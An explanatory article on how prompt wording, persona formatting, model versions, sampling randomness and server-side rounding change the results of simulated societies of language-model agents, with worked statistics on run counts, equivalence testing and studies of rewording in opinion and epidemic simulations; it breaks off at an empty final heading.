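# How prompts, personas and model versions change the outcomes of simulated agent societies

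## What an agent-society simulation consists of

In an agent-society simulation, several language-model agents interact over many rounds while a researcher records what the group does. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time giving it a prompt (the input text) and turning its answer into an action. A group of agents becomes a society when each agent's actions become part of the others' prompts. Since 2023 researchers have built such societies to study cooperation, social norms, polarisation, markets and epidemics, and some now use them to test content-moderation rules or public-health measures before anyone imposes them on real people.

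The results of a simulation describe what the group did, such as cooperating, splitting into camps or collapsing. These results may depend on how someone wrote the prompts, what characters they invented and which model they picked. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which proposes a way of developing such simulations, lists prompts, personas, memory, model choice and the coupling between agents and environment as things that behaviour can depend on. If a finding about cooperation disappears when a character description is retyped as a bullet list, the finding depends partly on the formatting of the prompt.

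### One agent's turn

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest example to follow. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does, yet two players who always cooperate finish well ahead of two who always defect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran ten-round games of this kind between pairs of agents and published its prompts in full.

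Each turn starts from a template, a fixed text with gaps. The program first fills in the persona, the part of the prompt that tells an agent who it is. Here the persona is a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff and studies the opponent for patterns to exploit. The rules come next: the number of rounds, the two actions, the payoffs, and a note that the other player is also a model with the same prompt framing. The program then pastes in the history of earlier rounds. The template ends with an instruction to answer in JSON, a format software can read, with one field for the action and one for a short reason.

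The program sends all this to the model, and a parser extracts the action from the text it returns. If the parser finds no valid action, the program asks again, and if the second answer also fails, the program records a defection. A model that often breaks the format will therefore look selfish. The same group's earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), lists a parse-validity flag among the items saved for every decision, so anyone with the logs can check for these failures.

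Suppose Agent A cooperates and Agent B defects in round one. The program gives A 0 points and B 5 points, and adds the round to the shared record. In round two, A's prompt includes a history in which A cooperated and got 0 points, and B's prompt includes the same round from B's perspective. The rest of each prompt is unchanged. The model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent "remembers" only what the program includes in its prompt.

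Larger simulations add parts to this loop. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of the field, describes memory modules that store and retrieve past events, planning modules that let an agent follow a schedule it made itself, and actions that change the surroundings. For example, an agent can mark a toilet as occupied, which then appears as occupied in the prompt of the next agent that needs it.

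### Models, settings and runs

A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The same product name can refer to different weights at different times, so two research groups that report using "the same model" may have used different versions.

Even a fixed model version does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software draws from those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If two candidate words have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 79 and 21 per cent at 0.3, the default in Ye and colleagues' experiments.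 The less likely word is still drawn about one time in five, and if that word is "Defect" in round one, every later prompt in the game is different.

A run is one execution of a simulation, from the first round to the last. The seed is a number that fixes the simulation's random draws, such as which agents become active in a given round. It does not always fix the model's random draws, so two runs with the same seed can still differ. The configuration is everything the researcher sets before the run, including the model version, prompts, personas, rules, network, memory length and temperature.

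The unit of statistical analysis in these simulations is the run. Agents within a run react to one another, so a run with a hundred agents gives one observation of a society, not a hundred independent observations. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times.

### What counts as a collective outcome

A collective outcome is a quantity measured across the whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual measure is the cooperation rate, which is the share of moves that are cooperative. For example, two agents make 20 moves in ten rounds, and if 15 are "Cooperate", the rate is 75 per cent.

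Clustering by opinion takes a little more arithmetic. Ye and colleagues also built a small social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed stance on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds an agent becomes active with a probability of 0.3, receives up to five recent posts from its neighbours in the network, and then posts, reposts, replies or stays silent. Since nobody's opinion can change, the simulation measures who engages with whom and leaves persuasion out. The main measure is stance assortativity:

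$$r = \frac{O - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $O$ is the share of reposts and replies that stay within a stance group, and $E$ is the share expected if agents chose targets regardless of stance, given how much each group sends and receives. If 60 per cent of interactions stay within the group and chance would produce 40 per cent, then $r$ is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or about 0.33. Zero means random mixing, and a negative value means agents interact with the other side more than expected by chance.

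The outcome of a simulation can be a simple count. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Each town had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, for actions such as voting at the town hall or punching a neighbour. An agent died when its energy ran out or when the others voted to remove it. The researchers counted the agents still alive at the end and the crimes committed, meaning successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. Because they left out failed attempts, a town where agents often tried to commit crimes and failed could have the same crime count as one where agents rarely tried.

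### From hand-written rules to prompts

Simulations of this general type are half a century older than language-model agents. In an agent-based model, many individuals follow rules and a group pattern results. In the classical models, the modeller writes every rule by hand. The best-known example is the segregation model in the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which starts with 70 counters of two kinds in a random line. A counter is discontented if fewer than four of its eight nearest neighbours are of its own kind, and it then moves to the nearest spot that meets this requirement. At the start, 26 counters were discontented. After two rounds of moves, none were, and the line had formed six solid blocks. On average, about 81 per cent of a counter's neighbours were then of its own kind, although the rule required only half.

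Everything that can be varied in this model is a number or a short explicit rule. In *Models of Segregation*, the memorandum in which the work first appeared, Schelling (1969) named the ratio of the two groups, the demand for similar neighbours and the size of the neighbourhood. The article added the rules of movement and the starting arrangement, and reported what happened when some of these changed. With three neighbours on each side instead of four, the same starting line settled into ten groups averaging seven members. On a checkerboard, Schelling found that the order in which counters moved greatly affected the particular pattern but had little effect on its character. This is a claim that the conclusion that mild preferences produce strong sorting is robust to the changes tested, although the details vary.

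Later modellers made such tinkering standard procedure. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019), a guide for biologists who simulate systems such as tumours, explains how to vary parameters one at a time or all together, and how to work out how many runs are needed to limit the effect of chance on the results. Even so, Larooij and Törnberg recall that many classical models were acutely sensitive to starting conditions, that researchers could almost never replicate them, and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs. Modellers did have tools for checking their work, and because their parameters were numeric, they at least knew what to check.

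A language model replaces the hand-written rule. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) makes a minimal version of this change: it keeps Schelling's dynamics and uses a language model for one task of one agent, judging which neighbours are similar to it. In most agent societies the model does much more, often making the whole decision, and the rule is written as a paragraph of English instead of a line of code.

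The wording of a prompt has no natural scale. A modeller can raise Schelling's demand for similar neighbours from 50 to 55 per cent, then to 60, and watch for the point where the pattern changes. A phrase such as "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" has no next value, there is no midpoint between prose and a table, and two prompts a few characters apart may not produce similar behaviour. Ye and colleagues describe prompts as a textual, high-dimensional and semantically opaque surface to perturb. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated epidemic, makes a similar point and adds that checking many prompts can become prohibitively expensive by the standards of traditional models. In the social network above, with three agents in ten active over 15 rounds, a run takes about 450 calls to the model, so 30 runs of a single wording take about 13,500. By contrast,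 Schelling told readers they could check his checkerboard result in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

### Changing the description or changing the system

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one part of a configuration while the rest stays the same. The sensitivity of an outcome to a perturbation is how much the perturbation changes the outcome's average. The conclusion a researcher should draw from a large change depends on the kind of perturbation that caused it. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the text from changes to the system that the text describes.

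A representation change alters how the same content is presented to the model. For example, the strategic persona can be changed from two sentences of prose into a bullet list that keeps the goal, the advice to study the opponent and the competitive attitude. A design change alters the simulated system itself. For example, doubling the network agents' memory from two rounds to four lets them act on information they did not have before. Swapping the model is also a design change.

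If a change in representation, such as describing the agents in bullet points, moves the outcome a lot, the simulation has a problem. No theory of cooperation predicts that people become less cooperative when they are described that way. A longer memory, however, might well change how real people behave, so a shift in the outcome after giving agents more memory could be informative.

Changes of representation and changes of content can be hard to tell apart. One variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma instructions keeps the payoffs but renames the moves, so that defecting becomes exploiting the other person for personal gain. Ye and colleagues class this as a representation change because the rules of the game stay the same, but they treat it as relevant to claims about cooperation, as they do any feature with a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. However, this is arguably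 a content change, because "exploit" adds a moral judgement that "defect" lacks. Researchers have to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and they should report that judgement along with the texts.

### Stand-ins for people, or AI systems in their own right

Researchers run agent societies for two different reasons. Many want to learn about people. Ye and colleagues limit their argument to this use, in which human-like agents interact and produce patterns meant to resemble collective human behaviour. They exclude teams of agents built to complete tasks. When the aim is to learn about people, a difference between models is usually an artefact, because the people being studied are the same whichever model the researcher uses. If one model's agents cooperate and another's defect in the same game, at most one model can be right about human players. Data on real players might show which,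 and the difference would then be of some use in choosing a model. Larooij and Törnberg also raise the possibility that a model simply repeats what its training texts contain about a familiar situation, in which case even two models that agree may do so only because they were trained on the same texts.

Other researchers want to learn about the agents themselves. Companies are starting to deploy AI agents that work continuously alongside agents from other vendors, and a model that behaves well alone may not do so among other agents. Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should therefore examine the whole deployed system, meaning the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. They gave several towns the same roles, rules and starting conditions, changed only the model behind the agents, and compared how the towns differed. Testing sensitivity to wording is also useful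 here, because operators will write their agents' instructions in many styles and would benefit from knowing beforehand whether some produce worse societies.

A gap between models still needs checking in this second use, because the program that runs the simulation can cause it. If one model's answers fail to parse more often than another's, and the program records each failure as a defection, the cooperation rates will differ even where the models choose the same moves.

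The same experiment can be used to study language models or to study people, and studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma do not always separate the two. Ye and colleagues note that researchers have used the game both to call language models cooperative or selfish and to compare their play with that of humans. A cooperation rate measured on GPT-5.2 is direct evidence about that model under one configuration, and researchers need to compare it with human data before drawing conclusions about people.

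## Telling a real shift from run-to-run variation

Two runs of the same configuration usually give different cooperation rates. Before attributing a change in outcome to a new prompt, a researcher has to know how much the outcome varies when nothing relevant has changed. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) measured this directly in a chain of agents that diagnoses rare diseases, rather than in a simulated society. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that work only after the diagnoses have been ranked, so no removal could affect the ranking. The share of the 624 patients whose correct disease was ranked first still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each rerun called the diagnosing agent again at a temperature of 0.3.

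### Why the same configuration gives different results

The most familiar cause of run-to-run variation is the model's random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists others, including the servers that run the model and the program that assembles the prompts. In a society, a difference that starts with one random draw can become permanent. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for 40 rounds, and two of them had identical information. In theory those two should finish equally rich, but they finished far apart in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so when the two happened to bet differently, the loser was out of the market for good.

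The program around the model also makes random draws, for example when it assigns names, builds a network or decides who meets whom. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations differed between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. For two models, they differed more at temperature zero than at some higher temperatures. The researchers point to the names and identifiers in the agents' prompts as an explanation, because each run assigned them anew.

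The order of turns can also affect the outcome. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues randomised which player the program prompted first in each round. This turns any bias towards one position into noise, which averaging over runs can reduce.

With all these draws fixed and the temperature at zero, the text can still change. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and so does adding 0.0027 after that. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the final result up to 1.0078. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking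 Machines Lab, which found that served models are not deterministic mainly because the batch size varies with the load on the server.

To measure the effects of rounding, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation was zero with 32-bit numbers. In one example, the words "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in one set-up, and 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in another, so the most likely word changed from "know" to "have". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding also matters above temperature zero, and that it changes probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8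 the most and those near 0 or 1 hardly at all. Rounding therefore affects an agent's choice most when the agent is about equally likely to cooperate or defect.

Researchers who run their own models can now avoid variation caused by batching. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt routines whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent with such routines. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampling at higher temperatures repeatable. Users of commercial services usually have no such control.

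A run that can be replayed exactly is still only one of many that could have happened, and a small disturbance can change its outcome. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five agents debate three health-financing plans for 20 rounds, and could replay the debate exactly. They then slightly changed the model's internal state at points where two tokens were nearly tied, and followed 15 of the cases in which the text changed. The later text differed in all 15, and in three the agents chose a different plan. The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often such changes alter the decision.

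### Effect, sensitivity and the unit of analysis

Because a run is one draw from a range of possible results, the effect of a perturbation has to be a difference between expected values, meaning the averages that an endless series of runs would approach. If $\mu_0$ is the expected value of an outcome $Y$ under the original configuration, and $\mu_p$ is its expected value after perturbation $p$, the signed effect and the sensitivity, as Ye and colleagues define them, are:

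$$\Delta = \mu_p - \mu_0, \qquad S = |\Delta|$$

Cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents averaged 98.2 per cent with a prose persona and 23.0 per cent with a bulleted one. Switching from prose to bullets lowered cooperation by an estimated 75.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3.

Researchers have to average over runs before taking the absolute value of the difference between configurations. If the cooperation rate is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, two runs of the *same* configuration will differ by about 23 points on average. Averaging the absolute gaps between single runs would therefore show "sensitivity" to a change that has no effect.

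The averages are over runs, since agents in one run affect each other. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of eight copies of one model. After 30 rounds of talk about dividing a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had drifted further than those of copies that held the same briefing papers but never talked. The researchers also estimated the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is roughly the share of the variation among agents that lies between runs. It ranged from −0.079, in effect zero, to 0.129. The standard correction for a group of $m$ agents is the design effect:

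$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

At the top of that range, $D$ is about 1.9, so eight agents provide roughly as much information as four independent ones. If the same correlation held in a society of 100 agents, $D$ would be nearly 14, and the 100 agents would provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

A single run can also suggest personalities that do not exist. In the simulated traffic of *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), some drivers in a run seemed to have their own style, but the pattern did not recur in the next run. In most runs, variation between calls to the model was larger than variation between drivers.

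### What pairing by seed removes

Ye and colleagues run each seed once under the original configuration and once under the changed one, then analyze the difference within each pair. If both conditions have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the paired outcomes have correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. Pairing cancels much of the noise if the seed fixes something that strongly affects the outcome, such as the network or a random opponent's moves, since $r is then high. But if most of the noise comes from the model's own sampling, which the seed often doesn't control, $r$ is near zero and pairing helps very little. The benefit can also fade during a run, because once an agent acts differently in one condition, the same random number may determine different events in the two runs.

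*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a market simulated under five privacy conditions with ten seeds each. Runs with the same seed had the same early incidents. One provider's final market share ranged from 0.07 to 0.81 across the 50 runs. With one of the seeds, the provider suffered a critical incident in round 7 under all five conditions, and its final share still ranged from 0.07 to 0.44. The privacy conditions may explain some of that range and remaining noise may explain some, but the two can't be separated with only one run for each combination of seed and condition.

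### How much runs vary in published simulations

Few papers set out to measure run-to-run variation, but several give some indication of it. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run simulated companies, each model played ten times. Differences between models accounted for 64.8 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2 per cent, so a ranking based on one run per model would partly reflect chance.

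The spread between runs also depends on how strongly agents influence one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had 13 populations of agents recommend songs from a list of 48, with eight parallel worlds for each level of social influence. The researchers compared each song's market share between every pair of worlds and averaged the absolute differences. In most models, this average was larger under strong influence than under weak influence. A perturbation that makes agents pay more attention to each other may therefore change the run-to-run variation as well as the average outcome, so a standard deviation taken from another design may be badly wrong.

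*SocioVerse2* (2026) uses run-to-run variation as a baseline. The researchers ran classical rule-based models ten times per task to measure how closely each model's runs agreed, then scored language-model versions against the same reference, with only three runs per task for each language model. The best language model averaged 0.900, only about 0.01 below the agreement between the rule-based models' own runs. Without that baseline, the 0.900 would be hard to interpret.

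The number of runs varies widely between studies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticised earlier work for relying on single runs, and ran its simulated technology forum 30 times with different seeds. *The Energy Society* (2026) used five seeds per setting and warns against reading much into small differences. Emergence World had only one town per condition, so its results can't show whether a difference between towns came from the condition or from run-to-run variation.

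### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed in each condition depends on the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, and the smallest change worth detecting, $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of announcing a change when there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ if it is real. For the usual 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power, the two $z$ values, which come from the normal distribution, are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a 10-point change in cooperation when runs have a standard deviation of 0.2:

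$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.2^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 63$$

If every run ends in full cooperation or none, with equal probability, the standard deviation is 0.5 and about 393 runs are needed per condition. Halving $\delta$ quadruples either figure, and pairing runs whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

The formula can also be solved for the smallest change that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting. With 30 unpaired runs per condition, that change is about 14 points when $\sigma$ is 0.2 and about 36 points when it is 0.5. Thirty runs are therefore plenty for detecting an effect of 75 points but rather few for an effect of 10.

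The formula needs a value of $\sigma$, which must come from pilot runs. Classical modellers have a more thorough procedure, which Hamis and colleagues call consistency analysis. The modeller makes 20 batches of $n$ runs each with the same configuration, then compares batches by the probability that a random run from one has a higher outcome than a random run from another, counting ties as half. Identical batches score 0.5, and the modeller raises $n$ until the scores stay within 0.06 of 0.5. Testing $n = 50$ takes 1,000 runs, which is easy with a rule-based model but expensive when every decision is a call to a language model.

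### When runs end in one of two ways

The average is sometimes a poor summary of a set of runs. In another of Qian's experiments, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward peaked at position 12, a rival bonus was available only at position 0, and agents also earned something for standing together. With the two rewards fairly close in size, eight runs of one configuration ended with average positions of 10, 13, 13, 12, 14.6, 0.3, 10 and 12. Seven runs gathered on or near the first reward, one settled almost exactly on the other, and none ended between 0.3 and 10. The mean across runs, 10.6, and the standard deviation, about 4.5, hide this split, because they could also describe a society that hovers around position 10 or 11 and wanders a good deal.

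Reporting the share of runs that reach each ending, and the average within each, is more informative than reporting only an overall average, which can hide a change. If every run of one configuration ends at 50 per cent cooperation, while half the runs of another end at zero and half at 100, the sensitivity of the average is zero even though the societies end very differently. Shares from few runs are imprecise, however. If one run in eight reaches an ending, the share is 12.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval is about 2 to 47 per cent.

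Pilot runs can underestimate run-to-run variation. In three of Qian's configurations, where the bonus at position 0 was at least twice the peak of the other reward, all eight runs ended at exactly 0. A researcher who piloted one of these would estimate $\sigma$ as zero and conclude that a single run is enough. That estimate would be wrong once a perturbation brought the two rewards close together.

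### Showing that an outcome did not move

With few runs, a result that is not statistically significant is not a sign of robustness. Zheng and colleagues note that comparing three runs with three others can never reach the 5 per cent level in a two-sided exact permutation test, which compares the observed split with every other way of dividing the runs. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, however large the effect.

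Even twenty runs per condition can be too few to detect a moderate shift. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published naming game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same letter. Each run settles on one of two letters, and the outcome is the share of runs that settle on M. In the baseline, that share was 35 per cent, with an interval of 18 to 57. Six variants, which changed details such as the memory format or how agents were paired, gave shares between 30 and 55 per cent, and run-to-run variation could explain these differences. But if the true shares were 35 and 55 per cent, an experiment with 20 runs per condition would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 94 runs per condition. Downes and colleagues therefore say that some of these choices may well have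 effects too small for their experiment to detect. Twenty runs were enough to detect the effect of a seventh variant, which settled on M in every run.

Statistical significance also doesn't show how large a shift is. In Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, one change to how the prompt presents the history moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation by 13.8 points, which was not significant. A change of persona format produced a significant shift in DeepSeek's cooperation of only 1.3 points.

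An equivalence test checks whether any change is small enough to ignore. Before the runs, the researcher sets a tolerance, the largest change that would leave the conclusion intact. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, they do so if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the tolerance. In Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, rewriting bulleted personas as prose changed stance assortativity by −0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95 per cent interval −0.015 to 0.010) and by −0.023 for DeepSeek (−0.068 to 0.022). Neither change was significant. With a tolerance of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, the Claude result is evidence of stability, but the DeepSeek result is inconclusive because a decrease of 0.06 remains possible.

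Showing that any change is smaller than a chosen tolerance takes slightly more runs than detecting a change of that size. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 and 80 per cent power, detecting a 10-point change in cooperation takes about 63 runs per condition, while showing that the change is less than 10 points takes about 69 if the true effect is zero. For all-or-nothing runs, the second figure rises to about 429. The tolerance should depend on the claim being tested. The claim that cooperation "usually prevails" can still hold after a 10-point shift, but a 10-point tolerance is too wide for checking a reported 5-point benefit from some policy.

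Testing many perturbations also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four ways of presenting the history give six pairwise comparisons, and six independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one. Ye and colleagues use Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With six comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one misses its threshold. They apply the correction separately to each model, type of change and outcome. This keeps the risk at 5 per cent within each of these groups, but one or two false alarms across the two dozen groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be surprising.

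An outcome can be called robust to all six changes only if all six equivalence tests pass. This means the tests need no correction for multiple testing to control false alarms, but it reduces the power to show robustness. If none of the changes has any effect, and each test independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing, all six will pass only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires each test to have a power of about 96 per cent.

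## Rewording the agents' instructions

Rewording agents' instructions without changing their meaning should not change a simulation's outcome. Researchers have tested this in simulated opinion dynamics, a simulated epidemic and simulated versions of classic experiments on people. They found effects ranging from none detectable to larger than the gap between the best and worst of eight language models. The results differ partly because the groups counted different things as a change of wording.

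### Opinion models with known answers

Researchers can test whether rewording the instructions changes an outcome, but they usually can't tell which wording gave the right one, because nobody knows how a society of language-model agents ought to behave. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the language model as a black box and comparing it with two classical opinion models, where the correct result at every step can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

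In the DeGroot model, each agent adopts a weighted average of the opinions around it:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, an agent ignores everyone whose opinion is too far from its own and averages the rest:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad N_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

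The set $N_i(t)$ contains the agent itself and the neighbours whose opinions are within $\varepsilon$ of its own. Suppose an agent has an opinion of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its neighbours are at 0.4, 0.6 and −0.8. With equal weights, the DeGroot rule moves the agent to 0.1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the Hegselmann–Krause rule leaves out the neighbour at −0.8 and moves the agent to 0.4. Over many steps, DeGroot agents in a well-connected network move towards agreement, while Hegselmann–Krause agents can settle into separate camps. A simulator that mixes up the two rules could therefore give the wrong result for whether a society polarises.

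A language model works with text, so Ju and colleagues put it between two translations. Encoding turns numerical opinions into posts. In the update, the language model reads the posts and writes a new one for the agent. Decoding uses a further prompt to read an opinion off the new post. The whole chain gives an estimate, $\hat{x}_i$, of the agent's next opinion:

$$\hat{x}_i(t+1) = \text{decode}\big(\text{update}\big(\text{encode}(x_1(t)), \ldots, \text{encode}(x_n(t))\big)\big)$$

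The error is measured by comparing this estimate with the classical rule's result for the same starting opinions. If positive numbers stand for one side of an issue and negative numbers for the other, estimates with the wrong sign are easy to count.

In the worst case that Ju and colleagues report, minor rewording raised the share of results with the wrong sign from 11.8 to 44.0 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Rewording had less effect in the other cases. Changes in whitespace also had an effect, though a smaller one than the paper's headline example suggests. In that example, error fell from 2.1 to 1.2, the largest change in 24 comparisons. None of the others changed by more than 0.4.

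The researchers reworded only the decoding prompt and kept the instructions for writing posts the same, so the new wording changed how the language model read the posts. The result therefore shows only a fault in measurement. This still matters because many researchers use a language model to classify what their agents write, and two wordings of the classifier's prompt could lead to different measurements of polarisation in the same society.

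Ju and colleagues describe the two decoding prompts as semantically identical, but one asks a yes-or-no question and the other offers a choice between two answers. A language model biased toward answering yes would make errors on the first but might answer the second correctly.

The set-up also made the task easier in two ways. In the Hegselmann–Krause test, ordinary code removed neighbours with distant opinions, so the language model never had to ignore anyone. And after each step, the agents restarted from the opinions given by the classical rule, so errors could not carry over to the next step. The study therefore measures errors in single steps, not how far a whole society would drift. Its language models are now at least two years old, so the error rates may not hold for current models, but researchers can repeat the comparison with any new model.

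### One verb in an epidemic

In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Ross Williams and Niyousha Hosseinichimeh reworded the agents' instructions in a simulation where the effects could build up. A hundred agents live in an invented town, Dewberry Hollow, and two start out infected with an invented virus. Each day, an agent's prompt gives its name, age, personality traits, job and symptoms, and the share of the town that the newspaper reports as newly infected, followed by the question of whether the agent should stay at home all day.

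An agent that goes out meets five others, and each meeting between an infected and a susceptible agent has a 0.1 probability of passing on the virus. An infection lasts six days, and a run lasts at most 50 days. If many agents go out, more of them fall ill, the newspaper reports a higher figure, and more agents stay at home.

The outcome is the mobility curve, which shows the share of agents going out at each level of new infections. Williams and Hosseinichimeh compared curves with a regression:

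$$M = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 C^2 + \beta_3 X$$

$M$ is the share of agents who go out, $C$ is the share newly infected, and $X$ is 1 for the changed prompt and 0 for the original. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much the changed prompt shifts $M$, on average, at a given level of infection.

| Change to the prompt | Shift in mobility (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
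| "is aware of" for "knows about" | −1.5 | no |
| "learns" for "knows" | −10 | yes |
| A line saying that the agent has enough savings | +9 | yes |
| 100 female names instead of 50 male and 50 female | 0 | no |
| 50 agents named Jose and 50 named Maria | −2 | no |

"Learns" made agents more careful, as the researchers had expected, because it suggests that the news is fresh. In a second version of the regression, which lets the effect of the wording vary with the number of infections, about 68 per cent of agents go out under "knows" and 59 per cent under "learns" when 1 per cent of the town is newly infected. The program repeats the same sentence every day, so agents given "learns" find out about the virus afresh each day of the epidemic, unlike most real people.

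In the original prompt, the agent goes to work to earn money to support itself. In the new one, it goes to work to earn money even though it already has enough savings. Williams and Hosseinichimeh expected agents with savings to stay at home more often, but they went out more. The gap was about 5 points when 1 per cent of the town was newly infected and about 15 points when 4.4 per cent was. The researchers suggest that the language model treats someone who works without needing the money as someone who enjoys going to work. That is a fair reading of the new prompt, since the agent has savings and goes to work anyway. Because the new wording changed both the agent's savings and its implied reason for working, the experiment can't show how agents would respond to savings alone.

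The paper names its language model only as "ChatGPT" and gives running costs as of June 2023. Its code closely follows the earlier simulation in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023), which ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version from March 2023. The later paper appeared in August 2026 and probably used the same version, which was more than three years old by then. Williams and Hosseinichimeh warn that the results may hold only for that version of ChatGPT.

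Each condition had only five runs, so the null results are weak evidence of no effect. With so few runs, a comparison of run averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is about twice the standard deviation between runs. The regressions have 316 to 383 observations each, but these must be days, because each regression covers only ten runs of at most 50 days. Days in the same run share one epidemic, so the regressions make the results look more certain than they are. That also casts some doubt on the statistically significant results, although chance is an unlikely explanation for shifts of 9 or 10 points in opposite directions.

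The null result for names is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study. In that larger simulation of 1,000 agents, Williams and colleagues found that, with other traits held equal, one gender had less than half the other's odds of staying at home. Yet the prompt printed in the later paper uses no pronouns, so only the agent's name reveals gender. If names have an effect that large, a town of 100 women should behave differently from a mixed one. Either the effect was specific to the larger simulation, or the later comparison missed a real difference.

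The abstract of Williams's dissertation, also called *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), states the finding about synonyms more broadly, reporting that synonymous rewording leaves epidemics statistically unchanged. The experiment replaced only one short phrase with a very close equivalent, however, and *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* acknowledges that more distant synonyms could still change behaviour. According to *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026), an earlier tutorial by Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, including Williams and Hosseinichimeh, found that outcomes were sensitive to both the wording and the order of the prompt.

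### Paraphrases across thirty experiments

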